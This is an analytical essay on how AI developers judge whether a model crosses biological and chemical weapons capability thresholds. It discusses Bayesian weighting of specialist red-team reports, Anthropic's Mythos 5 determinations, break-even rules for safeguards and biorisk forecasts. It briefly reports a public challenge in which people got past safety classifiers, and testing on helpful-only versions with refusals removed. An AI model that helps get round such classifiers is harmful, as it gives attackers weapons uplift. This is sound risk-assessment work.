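The second question is probably the most useful. If no test result could have changed a specialist's verdict, the verdict isn't evidence about this model. It may only reflect which side the specialist takes in Brent and McKelvey's dispute with their critics over tacit knowledge. The assessor should allow for that dispute once, as a general consideration, instead of counting it again with every new report.

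### A report as evidence with an error rate

An assessor can treat a specialist's report like a medical test that is sometimes wrong. Its value depends on how often the specialist would say the same thing if the model were over the threshold and if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these two rates with the assessor's prior, which is the probability before the report:

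posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if crossed) / P(report if not crossed)

Suppose the assessor's prior probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 0.20, so the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A specialist then reports "not crossed". The assessor thinks the specialist would say this 30% of the time if the model had crossed the threshold and 90% of the time if it had not. The assessor therefore multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.90, or one third, which gives odds of 0.083 and a probability of 0.077.

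A report of "crossed" would be much stronger evidence than a report of "not crossed". This specialist says "crossed" 70% of the time when the model is over the threshold but only 10% of the time when it isn't, so the odds rise sevenfold and the probability goes from 0.20 to 0.64. If two such specialists say "not crossed" and a third says "crossed", and their errors are independent, the probability only falls from 0.20 to 0.16. An assessor who simply followed the majority would miss how small that change is.

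This result depends heavily on the 30% miss rate, which assessors seldom know. The same "not crossed" report would lower the probability to 0.027 if the miss rate were 10%, but only to 0.14 if it were 60%. Assessors can roughly estimate a specialist's error rates by using seed questions or by asking the specialist, "If this model were over the threshold, how likely is it that your session would have shown it?"

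Specialists also tend to give ratings instead of verdicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 sets out a rubric that scores uplift from 0 to 4. A 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. These ratings don't settle whether the model crosses CB-2, so the assessor has to estimate how often specialists would give each one to models above and below the threshold. If 20% of specialists would give a 2 to a model above the threshold and 40% to a model below it, a single 2 halves the odds that the model is above it and lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.11.

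Averaging ratings can hide disagreement between experts. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a rating of 3, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. The average is 2, which none of them gave. The 0 might reflect a real weakness, but the specialist may also have prompted the model badly or met refusals. If these problems are about as likely with a model over the threshold as with one below it, the 0 should hardly change the probability that the model has crossed it.

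### Several specialists testing one snapshot

How far three "not crossed" reports should lower the assessor's probability depends on whether the specialists' errors are independent. If they are, the assessor multiplies the odds by one third for each report, and the probability falls from 0.20 to 0.009. If all three specialists read the same transcript and would inevitably reach the same conclusion from it, the second and third reports add nothing, and the probability falls only to 0.077. An assessor who wrongly treated those reports as independent would understate the probability by a factor of more than eight.

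Real panels usually fall somewhere in between, because their members run their own sessions but test the same snapshot. Suppose that if the model is over the threshold, there is a 20% chance that this snapshot doesn't show it, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also weakened it. In that case each specialist says "not crossed" 90% of the time, just as they would for a model below the threshold. If the snapshot does show the ability, each misses it only 15% of the time. The overall miss rate is still 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 30%, so one report has the same effect as before. Further reports are a different matter:

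| "Not crossed" reports | Independent errors | Same snapshot | Same transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.000004 | 0.048 | 0.077 |

In the "same snapshot" column, the probability never falls below about 0.048, however many specialists agree. Specialists can correct each other's oversights, but none can see an ability that the snapshot doesn't show. Two specialists who test separate snapshots with unrelated flaws bring the probability down to 0.027, lower than ten specialists can with one snapshot. A developer with money for a few more sessions should therefore usually spend some of it on a different version of the model, or on a team with its own way of drawing out the model's abilities.

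Specialists can also share a blind spot without sharing any data. Suppose the assessor doesn't know whether specialists with a particular training miss 10% or 50% of models that have crossed the threshold, and thinks both equally likely. The average miss rate is again 30%, but after three "not crossed" reports from these specialists, the probability that the model has crossed is now 0.021 instead of 0.009. This is another reason to choose specialists who disagree about tacit knowledge.

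### The Mythos 5 determination

Anthropic's June 2026 decision on Mythos 5 and CB-2 involved several groups of specialists and much interpretation by the company. Anthropic ran four exercises with people, three of them on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training to refuse harmful requests.

| Exercise | Participants | Version tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Internal and external specialists, including a biological defence panel from the consultancy Deloitte | Earlier, helpful-only | Chemists rated uplift at or near specialist level, above the biologists' median |
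| Biological uplift trial | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user | Earlier, helpful-only | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Chemical uplift trial | Seven PhD chemists with the model and three with only the internet | Earlier, helpful-only | Moderate uplift; plans plausible on paper but with practical obstacles |
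| Tabletop exercise | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Final | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

The red teamers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several reported that it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. Two biology experts rated it as equal to a knowledgeable specialist or better. Some reviewers said it gave design help that "few people could provide on demand", although this help stayed within what was already published. Anthropic describes several of the reports that it did a consultant's work as independent. The specialists may well have reached their views separately, but the red teaming used an earlier helpful-only version, so those views are not fully independent evidence about the final model.

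The tabletop exercise gave Anthropic its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. In this defensive task, each two-person team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three teams included plant disease specialists, two of whom were world-leading experts on this fungus or on resistance to it. The other three had general microbiologists. Independent experts rated two of the generalist teams' plans above every specialist team's on both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

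Anthropic concluded that access to the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This is plausible, but every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how large the advantage would have been without it. There were also only six teams, and if all were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. The result is consistent with the model closing the gap, but also with specialists keeping a small edge and being unlucky. The graders' time estimates can't replace a comparison without the model, because they are guesses about work that nobody did.

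When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones, the specialists did slightly better. But the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had written which plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The specialists' advantage came from spotting small technical problems, including a trade-off that the model hadn't flagged. The two exercises suggest that generalists with a strong model can write this kind of plan almost as well as specialists. They show much less about CB-2, which covers designing a weapon, testing it and using it.

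One automated test also counted in favour of CB-2. Mythos 5 had to predict whether modified shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. It did best overall and performed well despite misleading training data that had worsened earlier models' predictions, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement.

Two weaknesses weighed most heavily on the other side:

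- **Weak open-ended ideation and design.** The model recombined published knowledge reliably but rarely came up with anything that reviewers considered new. It also preferred complicated designs to simpler ones that were more likely to work.
- **Poor strategic judgement.** It went along with whatever approach the user proposed, and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. It also gave overoptimistic timelines and failed to see how errors build up over a long project.

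In Anthropic's view, the lack of any practical test of the model's biological designs compounded both weaknesses.

The decision also rested on two general considerations that the tests didn't measure. The first is that AI systems usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. Anthropic knows this best from software engineering but believes it also holds for biology, so it gave less weight to short trials and impressive scores. The second is that getting the best science out of a model still takes scientific expertise, experience with AI and often several attempts.

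The first consideration is reasonable, though it comes from the company's experience with programmers, not from the biologists it consulted. It is also mainly a reason to discount the tabletop exercise, which was the best evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. The second matters less for CB-2 than for CB-1, because the teams CB-2 describes already have scientific expertise and can hire someone who is good with AI, while a novice would find the same difficulty a real obstacle.

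Such general views can change the estimate substantially. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor again starts from a prior of 0.20, divides the odds by three because of the red teamers' doubts about ideation, and thinks the tabletop result is 2.5 times as likely if the model is over the threshold as if it is not. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving a probability of 0.17. If the assessor then decides that short exercises exaggerate real ability and cuts the 2.5 to 1.5, the probability drops to 0.11 because of a belief about AI tests in general, not because of anything a specialist observed about Mythos 5.

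Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not replace most forms of world-class expertise but may now do so in a few areas. It classed the model as below CB-2 but still restricted general access to the model's most advanced biology capabilities.

### Where the specialists' views changed hands

In the Mythos 5 determination, a specialist's view could lose detail at five points:

1. **From session to rating.** Red teamers scored uplift and feasibility on set scales. They also graded the feasibility of scenarios that they had helped the model to produce, so these grades partly measure their own skill.
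2. **From ratings to compiled feedback.** Anthropic's published account says that two biology experts placed the model at or above a knowledgeable specialist, but not how many experts gave a rating. Two out of two would mean something quite different from two out of ten.
3. **From feedback to the list of reasons.** The chemists reported that the model struggled to go beyond the published literature "without specialized prompting". In the list of disqualifying weaknesses, Anthropic omits this condition. A well-funded team could learn specialised prompting, so the condition matters for CB-2.
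4. **From the list to the decision.** The Responsible Scaling Officer works from written papers, and Anthropic's description of the process doesn't include a conversation between the officer and the specialists who ran the sessions.
5. **From the decision to the public summary.** Anthropic's summary gives weak ideation and poor recovery from critical errors as the main reasons. The second of these overlaps with poor strategic judgement but isn't quite the same. The summary also doesn't mention that the chemists' ratings were higher than the biologists'.

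The company's own subject-matter experts did some of this work, so the evidence did not pass from a specialist to a layperson at every step. But a microbiologist who summarises a chemist's report still knows the chemistry only at second hand, and the officer who makes the final decision may know all of the evidence that way.

Losing detail doesn't always favour the company. The statement that generalist teams did better "overall" overstates the result, because one of the three generalist teams did not beat all the specialists. An assessor who read only the conclusions would have thought the evidence for CB-2 a little stronger than it was.

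The system card for Mythos 5.1 is better in one respect, because Anthropic plots each red teamer's rating and prints the scales they used. But its summary says that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot, while the detailed account says that red teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only one. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses were more pronounced in the earlier snapshot, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. Someone who reads only the summary would not know to allow for this. The conclusions also cite "uplift trials" in a sentence almost identical to one written for Mythos 5, although the results section describes no separate uplift trial of Mythos 5.1.

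Broader reports condense the evidence further. Anthropic judges in the executive summary of its February *Risk Report* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help well-resourced actors to produce novel weapons. The summary omits which specialists informed that judgement and whether any of them disagreed. News coverage condenses the evidence again. According to a wire story on the August Risk Report, carried by Webull, the company "stopped short of saying" that its models can replace scarce expertise, which could mean either that it firmly denied this or that it was reluctant to commit.

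### What outside checks can add

Outsiders can check a second-hand judgement by testing the reasoning in the published account or by examining the evidence behind it. Only examining the evidence can reveal that a summary misrepresents what a specialist found.

An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 determination, published in September 2026, took the first approach. Judging from the public evidence, the reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. Their agreement adds little independent support for the verdict, because they relied on ratings and descriptions that Anthropic had selected. It does show that informed readers found the conclusion reasonable given the published evidence.

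Their criticisms are more informative. They objected that the determination relied too heavily on subjective work by a small number of people, possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave ratings on chemical weapons. They recommended recruiting more. More experts would help catch individual mistakes and make a lone rating of 0 easier to interpret. But if the new experts all tested the same snapshot, the benefit of adding them would soon level off, as the earlier calculation shows.

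The reviewers also wanted new automated tests for CB-2, since expert sessions may become too slow as models improve. They suspected that one existing test, on designing RNA sequences, understates what the model can do, and estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources. Anthropic's own results partly support this suspicion. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it was given more time, twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and eight earlier attempts to learn from. However, because it received the extra resources and the examples together, it is unclear how much each helped. Anthropic considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient for models of this class, and even with better tests, specialists would still need to be asked about judgement and originality.

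The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had not disclosed any third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to examine for other risks. Outside specialists did take part in the chemical and biological work. For instance, the Frontier Design Group ran the tabletop exercise, and independent experts graded it. But supplying a rating is different from judging whether Anthropic drew the right conclusion from all the ratings.

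The reviewers proposed, as a minimum, an arrangement described in SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic Risk Report. A third party would see all the non-public data behind a determination, get answers to follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusions. The third party could have asked how many biologists rated Mythos 5 and whether specialised prompting had solved the ideation problem. SecureBio has the expertise for this work, but it helped develop some of the tests that Anthropic uses, so it would be better placed to judge the red teaming than the value of those tests.

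METR has worked this way on another risk. The evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of a report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on evidence readers couldn't see.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but, as Mowshowitz points out, had not. He thinks it should at least request one next time.

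### Keeping more of what the specialists know

The simplest improvement is to ask every specialist for a number, because a reader can't tell whether "weak at generating new ideas" means 5% or 35%. At the end of a red teaming session, before hearing what anyone else found, each specialist could give an exceedance probability for the exact question the developer has to answer. They should also estimate how likely they would have been to see the same results if the model were over the threshold, and if it were not. This would add perhaps fifteen minutes to a session of hours or days.

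Some specialists will object that they saw only part of the evidence, which is a good reason to collect both the exceedance probability and the two likelihoods. The exceedance probability reflects the session and everything else the specialist believes, while the two likelihoods isolate what the session added. Suppose three specialists all start from 0.20, and each moves to 0.077 after a session. Averaging their answers gives 0.077, which is right if they all relied on the same transcript. If their evidence and errors were independent, the assessor should combine the three updates, which gives 0.009. The usual pooling rules give the same result in both cases, so the record has to show which evidence each specialist saw.

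Specialists should also have a chance to correct the summary. Before the final decision, the developer could send each of them the sentences that rely on their work and ask whether they are accurate, include every important condition and give the right emphasis. A chemist would probably have noticed the missing words about specialised prompting. Specialists should be able to correct the account of their own findings but not negotiate the verdict, and the developer should report any objections it didn't accept.

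Specialists could also catch simple factual slips, such as counting a missing answer as "no problem". If two members of a three-person panel saw no problem and the third didn't answer, that slip would turn their answers into a unanimous result.

The person who makes the determination could also spend half an hour with the most worried specialist and half an hour with the least worried, asking each what would have changed their mind. Hearing both arguments won't give that person a specialist's knowledge, but it will help them tell whether the two disagree about the model, the wording of the threshold, or tacit knowledge.

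The developer can also show which steps in its reasoning are second-hand. For Mythos 5, a short table next to the verdict could have looked like this:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found new. | Specialists' reports, as compiled by staff |
| Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team. | Independent graders' scores |
| The helpful-only and final versions have similar abilities. | Anthropic's expectation, with no direct comparison |
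| AI models do worse in real work than on tests. | Anthropic's general view, mainly from software |
| The model doesn't replace most world-class expertise. | Anthropic's inference from all of the above |

The third claim stands out because Anthropic could have tested it. One or two red teamers could have repeated part of their work on the final model before its release, with permission to bypass its refusals. If they had found the same weaknesses, the assessor would have had better reason to apply the earlier reports to that model.

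## Turning a probability into a decision on safeguards

A 10% probability that a model exceeds the threshold can be high enough to justify safeguards, even though the model is probably below it. People fit smoke alarms in houses that will probably never burn because an alarm costs little compared with what it might save. A developer can make the same comparison for safeguards to work out how high the probability has to be to justify them.

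### The break-even rule

Let p be the exceedance probability, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the expected loss they would avert if the model is over the threshold, in the same units as C. Suppose for now that safeguards avert nothing if the model is below the threshold. They then avert an expected loss of p × L, so they are worth applying when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20 units if the model crosses the threshold. They break even when the probability of crossing is 1/20, or 5%. At 10%, they avert an expected loss of 2 units, twice their cost. At 3%, they avert only 0.6 units, less than their cost.

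L covers only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If a model over the threshold adds an expected harm of 25 and the safeguards stop 80% of it, L is 20. If half of the attackers they stop would instead do as much harm with another company's unprotected model, L falls to 10 and the break-even probability rises to 10%.

Safeguards also do some good when a model is just below the threshold, because danger increases gradually with capability. If they avert a loss of 0.5 in that case, the expected benefit is 20p + 0.5(1 − p), which exceeds the cost of 1 once p passes about 2.6%.

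The probability that justifies safeguards also depends on whose losses are counted. An epidemic would harm society as a whole, while the developer pays for the safeguards and may lose customers over them. A company that counted only a tenth of the loss would set L at 2 and wait until the probability reached 50% before adding safeguards. L should therefore be the loss to society, and C should include the burden on legitimate researchers whose questions the model refuses to answer.

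A developer can apply the rule to each safeguard separately. In this illustration, each row gives the cost and benefit of adding one safeguard to those above it:

| Safeguard | Added cost | Added loss averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Classifiers that block dangerous requests | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Advanced biology for vetted users only | 3 | 15 | 20% |
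| No release at all | 30 | 40 | 75% |

A probability of 10% justifies monitoring and classifiers but not the other safeguards. The five-person panel's answers pooled to 10%, 13% or 21%, depending on the rule, and only the 21% given by the mean would justify restricting advanced biology. This is one more reason to choose the pooling rule before anyone answers.

### How uncertain the inputs are

Most of the other inputs are also judgements, and some are much less reliable than the exceedance probability. The cost of safeguards is the easiest to estimate, but developers publish little about it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the extra computing cost of its classifiers as moderate and acknowledges that they may sometimes block legitimate queries, but gives no figure for either.

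Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives some evidence of how much the safeguards stop. It describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. But the challenge used earlier classifiers, and attackers may improve with practice, so somebody still has to guess what share of determined attackers the current system would stop.

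The loss is the most uncertain input. Anthropic wrote in the same report that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the expected damage. Part of the difficulty is measuring uplift. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that variable biological data and tacit knowledge make it hard to set a credible baseline.

The estimate of the loss also depends on who makes it. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on an earlier forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 1%. If two assessors' values for L differed by a factor of a hundred, their break-even probabilities would too, even if they agreed about the model.

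When the loss is uncertain, the rule uses the average loss, which can be far above the middle estimate. Suppose an assessor thinks the averted loss is equally likely to be 2, 20 or 200. The break-even probability is 5% using the middle value, but about 1.4% using the average, 74. So uncertainty about the size of a catastrophe can be a reason to act earlier.

A developer's decision on safeguards implies a judgment about these inputs, even if the developer considers them too uncertain to write down. If it applies safeguards at a 5% probability, for example, it is acting as though the loss they would avert is at least 20 times their cost.

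### The rule-out standard

The rule-out standard (safeguards apply unless the developer can rule out a crossing) also has a cut-off, but the developer doesn't state it. No test can reduce the probability of a crossing to zero, so "ruled out" has to mean "below some small probability". Two developers who both estimate a 4% probability of a crossing could therefore follow the standard and make different decisions. One might treat anything under 5% as ruled out and release the model without further safeguards, while the other might require less than 1% and apply them.

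Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The word "sufficiently" implies a cut-off for the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, but doesn't state it. A 5% cut-off makes sense if the safeguards would avert a loss 20 times their cost, and a 1% cut-off if the loss is 100 times their cost.

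An assessor who wants the model released, and knows that an estimate of 5% triggers expensive safeguards, can write 4%. This is a reason to keep the cut-off vague, but a company that wants to release the model could then decide afterwards that 8% was low enough. Having an outsider collect the estimates reduces the assessor's temptation and still allows the cut-off to be stated in advance.

### Claude Opus 4

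The best-known use of the rule-out standard for CBRN weapons is Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections, but expected that a model in the near future might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore started preparing the safeguards early. Early preparation also lowers the break-even probability, because less of the work remains when the developer makes the decision.

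Anthropic then released Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3, without having determined whether the model needed those protections. It called this a "precautionary and provisional action", in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter there was confused about the difference between a model that has reached the threshold and one that the company treats as if it had. For users there is hardly any difference, since the same classifiers block the same requests. But a company that only treats a model as having reached the threshold has made no claim about what the model can do. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

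Being able to reverse a safeguard favours acting early, because a developer can switch off a classifier later but can't recover stolen model weights or make somebody forget a working protocol.

The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that, as test scores rose, the company "could no longer confidently rule out" meaningful help to people with a basic scientific background. In the company's planning trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. A 2024 laboratory pilot with an earlier version of Claude had found no sign of uplift, but it involved only eight people and fairly basic protocols. Even the participants without the model did surprisingly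 well, which left little room for it to help, so the pilot should hardly have lowered anyone's probability.

In the same decision, Anthropic ruled out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3. It reached opposite conclusions about ASL-3 and stronger protections but published no probability for either. Readers can't tell whether the chance that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 was closer to 10% or 60%, or how small the chance of needing more had to be for Anthropic to rule it out.

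### Precaution at OpenAI and under CB-1

Other companies did much the same in 2025. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July, it treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help novices enough to meet that threshold. Multiple companies added safeguards to new models that year because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026).

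OpenAI and Anthropic described similar decisions differently. OpenAI labelled its model "High" as a precaution, while Anthropic applied safeguards as a precaution and left open whether its model had crossed the threshold. A list of "High" models therefore includes both models that OpenAI believes have crossed the threshold and models about which it is unsure. This makes the list unsuitable as a record of confirmed crossings, for instance for scoring past exceedance probabilities.

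By 2026, Anthropic was routinely treating its strongest models as CB-1 models. It can do this without being certain that they are, because the rule requires only a probability above the cut-off. A summary can easily omit this uncertainty. *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-generated summary on gentic.news of a post from the forum LessWrong, says without qualification that Mythos 5 "meets" CB-1. It also notes that Anthropic, in discussing its revised policy, expects developers to spend significant time in a "zone of ambiguity" between safe and dangerous.

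### The objection about the higher threshold

According to the argument that gentic.news summarises, unclear evidence about CB-2 tends to lead to a verdict of "not crossed". A developer needs evidence that a model can support nearly a whole weapons project to conclude that it has crossed the threshold, but only has to point to one stage where the model is weak or untested to conclude that it hasn't. Such a stage will always exist because nobody runs the whole project as a test. The reasons Anthropic gave for its verdict on Mythos 5, such as weak ideation and untested biological designs, fit this pattern, though they may also be correct.

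Anthropic added safeguards for both thresholds despite its verdict on CB-2. If the concern is misuse, those safeguards matter more than the verdict. However, no rule set in advance required them. Anthropic could leave them out for the next model, even with identical evidence, and outsiders couldn't say it had broken its policy.

Under the break-even rule, a model can be correctly judged "below CB-2" and still warrant safeguards. If the probability that it crosses the threshold is 15%, "below CB-2" is the best guess, but safeguards with a 5% break-even point are clearly worth applying. Policies shouldn't make safeguards depend on the best guess, because a drop from 51% to 49% would then remove them. A weak stage should lower the probability according to how often models over the threshold would show the same weakness, but it shouldn't settle the matter by itself.

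The cut-off for CB-2 could be lower or higher than for CB-1. Novel weapons might do more damage, which would raise L and lower the cut-off. But the matching safeguards also hinder legitimate scientists more, because they restrict the advanced biology those scientists want most, and this raises the cut-off.

The LessWrong proposal would keep CB-2 and add warning levels below it. Developers would base these levels on measurable results, such as how much time a model saves in an uplift trial or how often a person had to correct it. They would commit to the levels before seeing the results, which would make an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Someone would still have to decide how much saved time is alarming, and the Amazon trial's preset margin shows how much such a choice can affect the verdict. A more flexible alternative would be to tie safeguards to preset probabilities, for example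 adding classifiers at 5% and restricting access at 20%.

### What experts expect if models gain these capabilities

Williams and colleagues (2025) ran the largest survey of the potential harm, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change if models had certain capabilities. Some capabilities arrived years earlier than the respondents expected.

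| Condition | Median specialist's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| Models match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Models enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows suggest that safeguards could remove nearly all the added risk. But a developer can't take credit for the whole reduction from 1.25% to 0.4%, because it also depends on a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The scenario also assumes that the leading models have closed weights, so people can't download them and strip out the safeguards.

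Most specialists expected models to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025, and that models had probably also met another of the conditions, which concerned long written answers. An assessor who still believes that a capability is years away will probably give too low a probability to a model that already has it. The briefing pack should therefore show recent scores next to experts' predictions.

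Models have met the condition, but a later survey gives reason to doubt that the annual risk is now 1.5%. The 77 people whom Parry and colleagues asked about the Active Site trial gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028, although models had matched the virologists months earlier. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents. The specialists in the first survey may have imagined a model of the 2030s, which would be more capable in many other ways too. If so, the early test results were weaker evidence of danger than the specialists had assumed.

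Laboratory results may be a better condition. Parry and colleagues found that the median forecast rose to 0.7% if a future trial showed 25% of novices succeeding with models and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of novices succeeded. But the respondents expected only 7% to succeed with models in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Given how far off the earlier dates were, these forecasts might also be too slow.

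A conditional forecast, such as the 1.5%, estimates the risk if a capability existed, but not the probability that a model has it. An assessor has to combine the forecast with the exceedance probability. If the threshold matched the survey's condition exactly and the exceedance probability was 20%, the annual risk would be 0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.3%, or 0.54%. In practice, the match is poor, because a score on a troubleshooting test is only a proxy for CB-1.

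### From capability to harm

A higher test score leads to harm only through a series of further events. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the steps from digital information through laboratory work and testing to the release of a pathogen. A model that helps with one step has less effect if the others remain difficult, and more if several become easier together.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts numbers on such a chain for attacks by one to five people acting without a state or an organisation. His model multiplies six quantities:

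1. the number of people with a given level of training
2. the share of them who could do the laboratory work
3. the share of those who would get past the practical obstacles and avoid being caught
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

He works through the chain separately for biologists with laboratory PhDs, people with a science or engineering degree, and everyone else. He then supposes that a trial shows AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus, and that an expert panel judges that it helps to produce satisfactory attack plans. Without mitigations, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises by a smaller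 factor because most of the newly capable people are in groups he considers less likely to try.

Part of the increase comes from his assumption that people outside the PhD group become twice as willing to try once an attack looks easier. No test of a model measures willingness, but it greatly affects the estimate. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises, to one in a million. Both changes together push expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

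GovAI, the research institute where Righetti works, summarizes the report online in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, but the summary's figures differ from those in the PDF.

| Source | Annual chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF, Righetti's estimate | 0.15% to 1.0% | 2,000 to 14,000 | About $100 billion |
| PDF, median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% to 0.6% | 2,000 to 8,000 | Not given |
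| Web summary | 0.1% to 0.6% | About 10,000 | $120 billion |

The PDF is probably the final version, because it includes thanks to the peer reviewers for their comments, and the report's entry on GovAI's *Luca Righetti* page uses the opening words of the PDF's abstract, not those of the web summary. The web summary gives 0.1% to 0.6% as the author's conclusion, but in the PDF those are the reviewers' medians, and Righetti's own estimate is 0.15% to 1.0%. Anyone citing his result should use the higher range and give the effect of AI as about 12,000 extra deaths a year, since 14,000 is the total.

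The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters, and Righetti advised them to spend about five hours each on their estimates. They had read a draft with his reasoning before answering, so their rough agreement with him only weakly confirms his estimates. Even so, some of their ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap. The typical range also widened along the chain, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and about a thousand for expected deaths.

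Righetti's figures can supply a value for L. His central estimate of the damage is $100 billion. If a developer's safeguards cost society $1 billion a year and would avert half of that damage, the break-even probability is 1/50, or 2%. His range for the damage runs from $10 billion, which gives a break-even probability of 20%, to $1 trillion, which gives 0.2%. An exceedance probability of 10% would justify the safeguards on his central estimate, but not at the bottom of his range.

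The central estimate is also a median, but the rule needs an average. If the simulated results roughly follow a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, the average is about four times the median. This would mean around 50,000 extra deaths a year and a break-even probability of about 0.5%. Most of that average comes from rare, very deadly outcomes that nobody can check, so a developer shouldn't rely too heavily on the 0.5% figure.

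Righetti's figures fit CB-1 much better than CB-2, because he considers only attackers with at most $1 million and leaves out states and larger groups. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the field concentrates on lone attackers with viruses and neglects states and terrorist groups. Righetti acknowledges the narrow scope and suggests treating his result as a lower bound on total biological risk. For CB-2, a developer would have to ask its specialists for a separate estimate of how much harm a well-funded team could do and what share of that harm the developer's safeguards would prevent.

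## Reporting the probability and its basis

If a developer reports only that its new model is "unlikely" to have crossed a threshold, readers can't tell whether that means 3% or 40%, how many specialists agreed, or whether any of them tested the released version.

### Threshold verdicts and risk ratings

Developers publish threshold verdicts about what a model can do and risk ratings about how much harm to expect. The two are easy to confuse, but a risk rating also depends on safeguards and on what attackers do.

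In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It gave novel weapons the higher risk rating even though it had judged its strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be below the capability threshold for them. This makes sense if the model's ASL-3 safeguards against help with known weapons work, but it means that readers cannot infer from a risk rating how likely a model is to have crossed a capability threshold.

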